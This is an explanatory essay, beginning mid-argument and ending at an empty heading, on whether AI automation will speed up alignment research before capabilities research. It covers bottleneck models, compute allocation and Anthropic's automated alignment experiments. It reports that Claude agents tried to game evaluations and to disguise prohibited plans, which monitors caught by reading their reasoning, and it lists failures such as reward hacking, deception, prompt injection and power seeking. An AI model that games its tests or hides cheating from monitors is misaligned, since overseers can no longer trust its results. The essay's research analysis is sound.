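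He also mentioned a reason to prefer faster progress now. If companies invest heavily only once AI can clearly replace a lot of human labour, progress may come in a sudden burst. If they are already using the available computing power well by then, later progress should be steadier. Faster progress now would therefore give up early years in exchange for a slower final stretch. In Soares's model, all years count equally, so the exchange helps only if it makes the total time longer. It looks better if the essential serial steps involve studying advanced systems, because early years then contribute little to those steps.

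The two men also disagreed about how much danger there was. In 2019 Christiano put the chance of losing most of the value of the future through misaligned AI at around 10%, and thought a good solution was likely even without special effort from people worried about the long term. Someone who expects that has less reason to worry about each year of research time lost.

### How slow steps limit the total speedup

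Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the effect of a slow step on a whole project. Suppose that a project takes one unit of time today. AI cannot speed up a share u of that time, but makes the rest k times faster. The project then takes u + (1 − u)/k, so the total speedup is

1 / (u + (1 − u)/k).

However large k becomes, the speedup stays below 1/u. The table shows the results for some invented values of u:

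| Share that AI can't speed up (u) | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Suppose u is 5% for capabilities research and 20% for safety research, and each field has five years of work left at today's pace. If AI makes the rest of the work 100 times faster, capabilities research takes less than four months and safety research takes about a year. The imbalance grows as AI improves. Capabilities research speeds up about twice as much as safety research when the rest of the work goes 10 times faster, and nearly four times as much when it goes 1,000 times faster. If the shares were reversed, safety research would speed up more than capabilities research by the same factors.

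The share u is measured in time, not labour. Soares's long parts are only a tenth of the labour, but with enough staff they take up all 25 years. If AI could do the other nine tenths instantly but could not speed up the long parts, the project would still take 25 years.

Amdahl's law is also an argument against forecasts of very fast capabilities research. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies it to AI 2027, a detailed forecast in which AI speeds up AI research 250-fold once it is vastly better at the work than the best human, and 2,000-fold once it is superintelligent. Under the law, a 250-fold speedup is possible only if the share of the work that AI cannot speed up is below 0.4%, or about one working day a year. The post argues that AI research includes so many different activities, from cleaning data to designing evaluations, that some are bound to be hard to automate.

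The forecasters countered that the formula assumes a fixed list of steps, while good judgement can shorten the list. For example, an AI system might carry out experiments no faster than people do but be far better at choosing them. If carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time, the formula caps the speedup at 2, but the real speedup could be larger because fewer experiments would be needed. The post's reply was that this would not get around every bottleneck, and that the skill of choosing experiments would probably emerge late.

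In the discussion that followed, one of the forecast's defenders explained that its automated researcher would probably have to rival the best human experts at basically everything except vision. Humans would then have very little left to do, so u would be very small. The post's author conceded that the objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding. The dispute is now about how soon such a system will exist.

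*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into an economic model. More efficient AI lets a company run more automated researchers on the same computing power, which resembles raising k. More capable AI takes over tasks that only humans could do before, which resembles lowering u. In one scenario, productivity on the automated tasks rises rapidly, but the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly, so those tasks come to determine the overall pace.

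Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, considers a third factor besides the share of tasks that AI performs and its productivity at them: the strength of the bottlenecks. Amdahl's law assumes the strictest possible bottleneck, in which extra work on one task can never make up for too little work on another. Bottlenecks in real research are usually weaker, so the figures in the table are too pessimistic wherever researchers can find a way around a slow step.

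### More copies, faster thinking and better judgement

In another respect the formula is too optimistic, because it lets k grow without limit. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) points out that standard economic models make the same assumption, since they treat each doubling of the number of researchers as speeding up progress by a constant proportion, however many there already are. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

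Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", which is whatever helps researchers divide work, coordinate it and put the results together. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them all at once. This leads to three cases once AI research is automated:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard forecasts of accelerating progress hold.
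- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology under study, progress still accelerates without limit, but less quickly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

We don't know which case applies, and Trammell writes that the relevant quantity has "barely been studied". AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with everything the others know and can share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects this to bring a large but limited one-time improvement. But today's copies think too much alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. This similarity matters for Soares's account, in which fields depend on newcomers who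 think differently to replace bad concepts. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

AI can speed up research by thinking faster as well as by running more copies. Faster thinking reduces the time needed for steps that must be done in sequence, and there is some evidence that current systems do this. METR's "time horizon" measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Kwa explains that this is the amount of serial human labour a system can replace with a 50% success rate, and that AI systems are usually much faster than people at the tasks they solve.

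*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* compares the value of faster researchers with that of more researchers by imagining an AI company whose researchers are all world-class, 50 times as numerous as at a normal company, and 50 times as fast. The post's best guess is that this company would make algorithmic progress about 20 times as fast. Under the harshest penalty for parallel work that its author had come across, which raises the number of workers to the power of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers would help only as much as making the original ones about five times as fast (50^0.4 ≈ 4.8). One reader thought a tenfold speedup was more likely than a twentyfold one, because a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over.

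Unfortunately, the number of AI researchers may grow more easily than their thinking speed. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* cites an estimate that a millionfold increase in effective computing power might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each more capable but thinking only four times as fast. In the post's example, the AI researchers think 30 times as fast as humans before this increase and 120 times as fast after it. If Soares's 25 years consisted purely of thinking, and AI systems could do that thinking as well as the best people, they would shrink to 10 months at the lower speed and two and a half months at the higher one.

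If both conditions hold, that calculation greatly weakens the toy model's argument. For safety research, the condition about quality is the doubtful one. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that alignment research is short of people who can turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which directions matter. AI can suggest ways to make a worry precise, but in Africa's view it can't yet replace the human who judges whether a suggestion captures the right worry. In March 2026 he thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months. As long as that holds, the chain of research steps will still depend on people thinking at human speed.

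### Waiting for experiments and for the world

Faster thinking does not shorten steps that consist of waiting. Training a model is a long series of calculations, many of which need the results of earlier ones. As Trammell notes, more computing power lets a company run more experiments side by side, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each one. Researchers may be able to adapt to some of these delays. A commenter on the post about slow corporations observed that the largest training runs take more than a week, so a company with only a week to work could not finish one. The commenter thought that if the field had always faced such deadlines, it would have learned to spread each run over more chips and finish it in a day.

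Some steps also have to wait for people and institutions. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists ethics approvals, data-sharing agreements, the training of new scientists, and peer review, which take months or years. These delays affect biologists far more than AI researchers, who can run most of their experiments on their own computers. Within AI, they probably affect safety research more than capabilities research. For example, Christiano described experiments on when people are good judges of a debate between AI systems. These need human participants, and better AI does not make the participants read faster. Outside reviews, such as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, also take human time.

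The kind of serial step therefore matters as much as the number of them. Soares placed the long serial chains of safety research in theory, which consists of thinking that fast and competent AI could compress. Capabilities researchers depend heavily on large training runs, which faster thinking can't shorten. On that basis, safety research might even end up with the smaller u. But safety researchers also have to experiment on the newest models, and can't start until those models exist. They also need human judgement for longer if their results are harder to check. Which field can be sped up more depends on how much time each kind of step takes.

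Nobody has measured u for either field. For capabilities research, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. This would show when extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work. Researchers could also study which past improvements depended on earlier discoveries and which people could have found in any order. Similar tests are possible for parts of safety research with a clear score, such as reducing a known and measurable alignment failure. They would reveal little about the conceptual work where Soares expected the longest chains, because nobody has an agreed way to measure progress on it.

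## Computing power, labour and incentives

Large training runs take computing power as well as time. A researcher with an idea for improving pretraining may write the code in a day, then wait weeks for enough chips to test it at a realistic size. A thousand more researchers would have more ideas, but they would also wait longer for chips. Proving a theorem about how learning systems acquire goals takes hardly any computing power, so a thousand competent helpers could make a large difference.

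The strongest argument that safety research could speed up first is that AI supplies labour, so it should help most where labour is scarce. Some safety research is theory, and many safety experiments use existing models, for example to test whether a monitor detects a model sabotaging a task. Capabilities researchers depend more on training new models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of released models.

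### Can labour replace computing power?

People disagree about how much a shortage of chips would hold back automated capabilities research. Better researchers might choose better experiments, or learn what they need from small ones, and make faster progress with the same chips. But if every promising idea eventually needs a test close to full scale, extra researchers will soon have little to do.

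Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily labour can replace computing power. When σ is above 1, labour can largely make up for a shortage of computing power. When it is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power caps research effort, however much labour a company adds. At zero, extra labour is useless without more computing power.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used more of it per employee. The strength of that response implies a σ of 2.58, which makes labour a good substitute for computing power. However, the largest models also grew, so experiments close to full size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted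 the near-full-size experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, are too few to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it amounts to assuming that the number of near-full-size experiments never changed. In the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training, although the two sources may separate research from training differently.

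Whitfill and Wu's formula can also show what a compute limit would mean for safety research. Research effort is

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is computing power, L is labour and γ is the weight of computing power in the work. Suppose that K and L both start at 1, K stays fixed, and AI multiplies L by 100. The table shows how much research effort grows in two invented fields, one that depends heavily on computing power and one that doesn't:

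| σ | Growth in effort if γ = 0.5 | Growth in effort if γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | 85 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 63 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 9 times |
| 0 | none | none |

The field that needs less computing power gains more in every row but the last, so if safety research is that kind of field, it has an advantage under a wide range of values for σ. The value of σ still greatly affects how much time there is. When σ is 2.58, effort in the compute-heavy field grows 35-fold, so capabilities could advance very quickly even while safety research speeds up more. When σ is 0.5, that effort only doubles. In the last row, neither field gains from labour alone, but a company could multiply the computing power of a small safety programme by taking a modest share from its other work. It could not do the same for capabilities research, which already uses much of the company's computing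 power.

More recent work leaves the dispute open. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on computing power "mixed". Small experiments may reveal little about what works in much larger models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones, and AI might improve the extrapolation. In 49% of the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI progress accelerates without any growth in computing power or human staff. The model includes the computing power needed to run AI researchers but not what they would need for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the acceleration.

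### What cheap labour can't supply

AI labour requires computing power. Even theoretical research that humans can do without it would need some if AI systems did the work, and would compete for it with every other use. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's current computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level at roughly today's running costs. Leading developers now employ only thousands of researchers. Labour would therefore be plentiful overall, but management would decide how much of it went to safety.

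AI may also supply the wrong kind of labour. If Africa is right that alignment research is short of good judgement, alignment theory is a poor example of a field that cheap labour can transform. It needs very little computing power, but it depends most on the judgement that AI cannot yet provide. Africa expects senior researchers to become more valuable as execution gets cheaper, and wants funders to stop paying for more capacity to implement ideas.

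### A forecast for ten research areas

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, an early-2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to weigh these considerations. It examines the order in which different areas of AI research will reach a tenfold speedup, and uses two imagined worlds to show why that order matters.

In the first scenario, AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold in 2030, and a single year brings advances comparable to those between 2015 and 2025. Alignment research gets its large speedup only in 2032 because it first needs new concepts and clear feedback. At a tenfold speedup, that two-year lag amounts to 20 years of capabilities progress at today's pace. In the second scenario, safety researchers solve key problems in alignment theory and interpretability in 2030, while capabilities research continues at its old pace because it depends on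 bigger training runs. By the time AI can speed up capabilities research in 2032, the safety solutions already exist.

To judge which world is more likely, the author compared five areas of safety research with five areas of capabilities research. The safety areas were interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight, AI control (preventing harm from systems that may be misaligned) and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The capabilities areas were pretraining improvements, post-training (later stages of training), training data generation, agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) and the efficiency of training and running models.

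Each area received a score from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores meaning that AI could speed it up more easily. The author skimmed papers, read AI-written reports about the daily work in each area, and made his own judgements. He also counted papers on Google Scholar to help score the amount of available data, and had a small Claude model rate ten papers per area to help score the need for insight. He then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for scores and took a weighted average, with his own judgement counting for five eighths. The exercise took about a week.

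The final score for an area is a weighted average of its seven scores. Alignment theory, for instance, scores 2.12 for task length, 1.50 for relying on engineering rather than insight, 3.00 for data, 1.38 for feedback, 10.00 for being limited by labour rather than computing power, 1.00 for scheming risk and 1.88 for economic incentive. With the author's weights, that gives

(1.0 × 2.12 + 1.5 × 1.50 + 0.2 × 3.00 + 2.5 × 1.38 + 2.5 × 10.00 + 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 1.88) / 8.6 = 4.04,

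where 8.6 is the sum of the weights. More than 70% of this total comes from the perfect score for needing labour rather than chips, yet alignment theory still ranks last of the ten areas. Agent scaffolding ranks first with 7.35, followed by efficiency with 7.09. Pretraining is the only capabilities area that falls among the safety areas, with 5.37, because chips limit it so heavily.

On average, safety research scores 5.21 and capabilities research 6.45. The next table breaks the gap of 1.24 points down by factor:

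| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Effect on capabilities' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Limited by labour, not computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Economic incentive | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
| Little harm from scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
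| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |

Only one factor favours safety research, and it nearly cancels the advantage that capabilities research gets from clearer feedback. Capabilities research's remaining advantage comes from several smaller factors.

### Changing the weights

The author says that his conclusions are sensitive to the weights and that he is quite unsure of them. Changing the two largest weights makes a big difference to the averages:

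| Weights | Safety | Capabilities | Lead of capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 5.21 | 6.45 | 1.24 |
| Feedback left out | 5.94 | 6.02 | 0.08 |
| Computing-power factor doubled | 5.85 | 6.00 | 0.14 |
| Computing-power factor left out | 4.03 | 7.27 | 3.23 |
| All seven factors equal | 4.34 | 7.02 | 2.68 |

The ordering therefore depends mainly on the author's judgements of how much clear feedback helps AI researchers and how much a shortage of chips holds them back. Someone who thinks that feedback hardly matters, or that chips matter twice as much as the author supposed, should expect the two fields to speed up at about the same time. With the other weights unchanged, safety research comes out ahead only if the weight on computing power rises from 2.5 to more than about 5.4. Capabilities research still leads by 0.94 if scheming is left out altogether.

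The averages also hide differences within each field. Doubling the computing-power factor moves interpretability, AI control and evaluations of dangerous capabilities ahead of post-training and data generation. But agent scaffolding and efficiency still rank first and second, because they have excellent feedback and a moderate need for chips. A company could keep advancing capabilities through those two areas while a lack of hardware delayed pretraining.

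These numbers are a way of organising one person's judgements, and the scale has no natural unit. Nobody knows what speedup a score of 6 corresponds to, so a one-point lead could mean a delay of months or years. The author also left out how easily researchers can work in parallel, where people slow the process down, and what happens when researchers move between fields.

One reader proposed adding a factor for work in which quantity matters more than quality. Many mediocre ideas for pretraining are of little use, but researchers in AI control could learn from thousands of examples of an AI system hiding a back door in code, even if the tricks would fool only amateurs. The author agreed that this factor would favour control, evaluations and data generation. Another reader noticed that the author's five capabilities areas were all based on the assumption that companies will keep improving today's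 kind of language model. If the next big advance requires an invention like the transformer, the design behind current language models, then capabilities research needs more creativity than the scores imply. The author accepted that his forecast would be much less relevant in that case.

### What companies gain from each kind of research

Economic incentive has a weight of only 0.5 in the forecast, though it shows one of the largest gaps between the fields. Companies can sell a more capable or cheaper model, and faster research helps them stay ahead of rivals. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first work that AI automates, partly because success would give a company a major competitive edge and partly because AI companies know their own work well.

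Companies have a commercial incentive to do some kinds of safety research. A company that wants to sell an AI agent has to stop it from deleting customers' files, and good evaluations help it avoid scandals and lawsuits. In the forecast, dangerous-capability evaluations accordingly score 5.38 for incentive and AI control scores 4.62, while alignment theory scores 1.88. A theory of how to align far more capable systems might benefit everybody, including competitors, but it would not improve the product a company sells next quarter.

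*alignment and ai progress* is more optimistic about incentives, arguing that companies will have to align their automated researchers to get any use out of them. The first such systems would probably be clumsy at deceiving the people evaluating their work, and a company that kept catching them would regard them as useless. Companies therefore have a strong reason to fix the misbehaviour they can see, but much less reason to look for the problems that worry safety researchers most, which leave the research output looking good.

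Raising the weight on incentives to 2.5, equal to the two largest weights, would increase capabilities' lead in the forecast from 1.24 to 1.98. Even that weight may understate the importance of incentives, because they also determine how many AI researchers each field gets. An area could be easy to automate and still make little progress because the company had assigned its chips to other work.

### How much goes to safety now

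Companies have published little about how they divide their resources. An exception is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how they allocate their computing power. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) that safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. Research and development driven by AI took about 12%.

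The 6% figure covers one week at one company and depends on what the company counts as safety work. It also leaves out the computing power that serves customers, so safety's share of the total is smaller. But if safety research needs fewer chips than capabilities research, its share of computing power understates its share of the effort. The 20% that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team is not directly comparable, because it was a share of all the computing power the company had secured.

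Publications are an even rougher guide. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts the research output of three companies and finds that safety's share at Anthropic has been falling. The count gives a short blog post the same weight as a major paper, which its author considers its biggest fault. A more basic problem, raised by a commenter on the post, is that leading companies rarely publish research that would improve their best models. Publication counts can therefore make safety look like a much larger part of their work than it is, and a company that publishes a lot of other research will look less focused on safety than one that publishes only its safety work.

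Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on running AI systems for research. This is a serious gap for predicting which field automation will favour, because as AI researchers replace human ones, how that spending is divided between safety and capabilities will come to matter more than how staff are divided.

### Will companies turn their AI researchers to alignment?

Plans to have AI align its successors usually assume that companies will assign it to this work once it is good enough. One critic doubts this because companies now put most of their human researchers on capabilities. The critic argues that if it will make sense to assign most human-level AI systems to alignment, it should make sense to assign most people to it now. Companies say they have to keep up with their competitors. They will probably still be only months ahead when they have human-level AI,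 so the same reasoning will apply.

The obvious answer is that circumstances will have changed, because today's systems are not dangerous enough to justify stopping capabilities work but human-level ones might be. The critic would find this more convincing if companies were already cautious, and thinks a company that plans to put safety first later should show it by doing so now.

CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, attributes a plan of this kind to Anthropic. On this reading, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and will then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month. Even if safety research were ten times as fast as today, a month would yield only ten months' worth of progress.

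A reader of the critic's post replied that companies may not need to change their priorities. If a company keeps spending 5% of its resources on alignment, that share will produce more and better research as its AI improves, and alignment might keep pace with capabilities. Alignment could even progress faster than capabilities if a chip shortage slows capabilities research more. The reader still thought that a larger share would raise the chance of success, and that pausing capabilities for a few years at roughly human level would help enormously.

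Whether a small fixed share of AI labour is enough for safety depends on how much capabilities research it takes to get from automated AI research to dangerous AI. Suppose that a company puts 6% of its AI labour into safety and 94% into capabilities, and that reaching a dangerous system takes 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work. Safety research will have received about 6,400 researcher-years by then, but only 64 if the dangerous system takes 1,000 researcher-years to reach. These totals do not depend on how fast the AI researchers work, since greater speed shortens the time available by the same factor as it increases the work done per month.

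The reply is therefore most persuasive if capabilities research becomes much harder as it advances, and weakest if a few easy discoveries would be enough. In that case, the company would have to give alignment a larger share of its labour before the discoveries were made, because doing so afterwards would be too late. Companies would also need to know roughly how much alignment work remains, and nobody does.

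### Benchmarks and ready-made proposals

The forecast treats clear feedback as the largest advantage of capabilities research, so it recommends turning more safety problems into ones where progress can be scored. Researchers could build more models with planted flaws, standard experiments for testing oversight methods, and simulated contests in which one AI system attempts sabotage while another tries to catch it. The forecast also relays a proposal for a benchmark of how well AI systems do safety research, which would show whether automating that research was working.

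Going by the forecast's own numbers, better feedback alone would probably not close the whole gap. The average feedback score for safety research would have to rise from 3.43 to about 7.69, slightly above the score for capabilities research. New benchmarks would also have to measure the right thing to help.

Ready-made research proposals address the shortage of insight. People would do the conceptual work in advance by specifying the question, the experiment and what would count as an answer, and AI systems would do the engineering once they could. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes a similar recommendation for a hypothetical US government project to build human-level AI. The project would prepare detailed agendas for using automated researchers to improve safety, and its board would limit those systems' authority.

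If such proposals raised safety's average engineering score to the level of capabilities research, the feedback score would need to reach only about 6.4 to close the gap. The two remedies therefore work better together. But good proposals come from the experienced researchers who, according to Africa, are already the scarcest resource in alignment. Writing proposals is probably still a good use of their time, because many AI systems can work from one proposal at once.

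The forecaster is most enthusiastic about safety researchers building tools to automate their own work now, because they would learn where the automation fails. He admits that the same tools could speed up capabilities research, but expects safety research to gain much more. That seems more likely for a collection of deception tests than for a general system that runs machine-learning experiments, which a capabilities team could adopt with few changes.

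### Reserving computing power

Better tools do not help if companies give safety researchers too few chips to use them. The forecast suggests that companies commit a fixed percentage of their computing power to automated safety research. It also suggests giving safety researchers new models before capabilities researchers get them, which would amount to a short deliberate delay. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider allocating computing power to safety research where companies' incentives fall short, alongside tax incentives, prizes and promises to buy useful results.

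Outsiders would need a way to check such a commitment. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job that runs on their chips, including the user, the model and the data, and publish how much computing power goes to capabilities research. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%, with 51% then serving customers. They think a company under pressure could evade the basic version of the scheme, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size would hardly matter when checking a fall from 66% to 20%, but a promise to devote 5% of computing power to safety would be much harder to verify, because the error could exceed the entire promised share.

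A company must also take the computing power for safety research from some other use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers during the takeoff period. Taking chips from customers makes their service worse but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking them from capabilities research does delay new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time. It also prolongs the company's exposure to risk at each level of capability and makes customers wait longer for better models.

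In Gan's model, the best source of extra chips for safety research depends on how much customers would gain from the end of the takeoff period. If they would gain a lot, delay loses a lot of value, so the company should take the chips from customers. If they would gain less, it should take some from capabilities research too. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, giving safety research extra chips from customers, most of them early on, lowers it to 51%. When the chance at full speed is 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases, the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research does less than one percentage point better.

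These results depend on the assumption that safety research turns computing power into knowledge that reduces the danger. If researchers lack good questions or can't tell which results to trust, the same chips will produce less safety than the model predicts. But Gan finds that a company loses little by committing a fixed share of its computing power to safety before it knows how productive safety research will be. The exception is safety work that also advances capabilities, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, because chips reserved for it would bring the dangerous systems closer.

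## What automated safety research has achieved so far

Reserving chips for safety helps only if automated researchers can turn them into useful results. Anthropic published two experiments on this in 2026. In each, a team of Claude agents outperformed human researchers on an alignment problem with a numerical score. The first team's winning method failed on Anthropic's production models. The second team's methods held up better on new tests, though mostly on small models.

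### Weak teachers and strong students

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study a small-scale version of this problem by having a weak model teach a stronger one. The weak model labels the training examples, with some mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. Researchers hope the strong model will outperform its teacher, because it already has the relevant abilities and only needs the labels to identify the task.

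The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student taught by the weak model − weak model) / (student taught with correct labels − weak model).

Suppose the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly and the strong model would score 90% if trained on correct labels. If the strong model scores 81% after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered 21 of the 30 points, or 0.7 of the gap.

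In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, nine Claude agents worked in parallel to raise this number on a set of chat tasks. Anthropic found that the agents did far better than a method human researchers had tuned. But when the company tried the agents' best method on its production models, it produced no improvement, The Decoder reported. The agents also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that the task was unusually well suited to automation and that most alignment problems are much harder to define and measure.

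The failed transfer is a serious weakness. An automated search keeps whatever raises the score, which can include tricks that work only on the models and data in the experiment. Anthropic discovered the failure by running a further test on the models it cared about, and could not have detected it from the score alone.

### Ten failures with a score

The second experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), included more tests of whether results carry over. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten alignment failures, one at a time, in small open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

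For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, a researcher picked a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result. A monitoring agent read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The researcher then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The researchers could see each other's scores and code, so they could build on what had worked.

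Each method was scored by the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed. Improving a model from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark, for example, closes half of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the scoring program combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other gets 30%, compared with 50% under an ordinary average. A method gets zero overall if it fails to improve performance on even a single benchmark.

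| Failure | What the model does wrong | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in how its goal is measured | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it knows to be false when under pressure | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 152 | 67% |
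| Social bias | Writes differently about people from different groups | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 188 | 39% |
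| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 221 | 26% |

The average is 59%. To check whether the improvement was real, Chen and colleagues held back one benchmark per failure from the agents. Some of these were quite different from the benchmarks the agents worked on, such as a prompt injection test in which the model used tools. Others were closer, such as unseen games from the same collection for power seeking. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten held-back benchmarks. The improvements also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

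The cleanest test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke another into misbehaving over several turns of conversation. It was the cleanest because the researchers had used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, but had not used Petri for any selection. Models trained with the selected methods did better than the untrained models on almost every type of failure and conversation length.

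The methods probably made the models somewhat less useful. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, school mathematics or the ability to follow instructions, but their check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following got worse in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The method that did so well on reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but the decline in instruction-following looks real because it occurred in all ten cases. Anthropic's summary was therefore too generous in claiming that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities.

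Cheating was less of a problem than in the first experiment. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none of them became a reported result. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, the agent imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a plan that the rules prohibited. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, where Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat, but Anthropic warns that future models may not.

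### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen's team then implemented and scored the same way as the agents' methods.

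The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, compared with an average of 20% for the ideas of six researchers. The best human idea came much closer to the agents' results, and Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than it.

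The contest favored the agents, which could see their scores and try again, while the humans got one attempt. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, and a researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem within a few hours. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, and note that researchers at leading companies might have had better ideas, given more time and stronger incentives.

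The agents took 6.4 hours, close to the humans' limit of eight, but they were much cheaper. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five of them working for 6.4 hours cost about $130. The team paid researchers $150 an hour, so one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. Neither figure includes the chips for training. At these rates, a company could afford to work on many more measurable failures at once.

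In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. This is limited evidence against the view that safety research is short of good human judgement, because in both groups people had already supplied the kind of judgement that Africa considers scarce. They had decided which failures mattered and which benchmarks measured them, and had inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for every benchmark they considered.

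The agents' own choices varied little. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same published technique. Chen and colleagues forced two more agents to propose something new. In Petri evaluations, their methods did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

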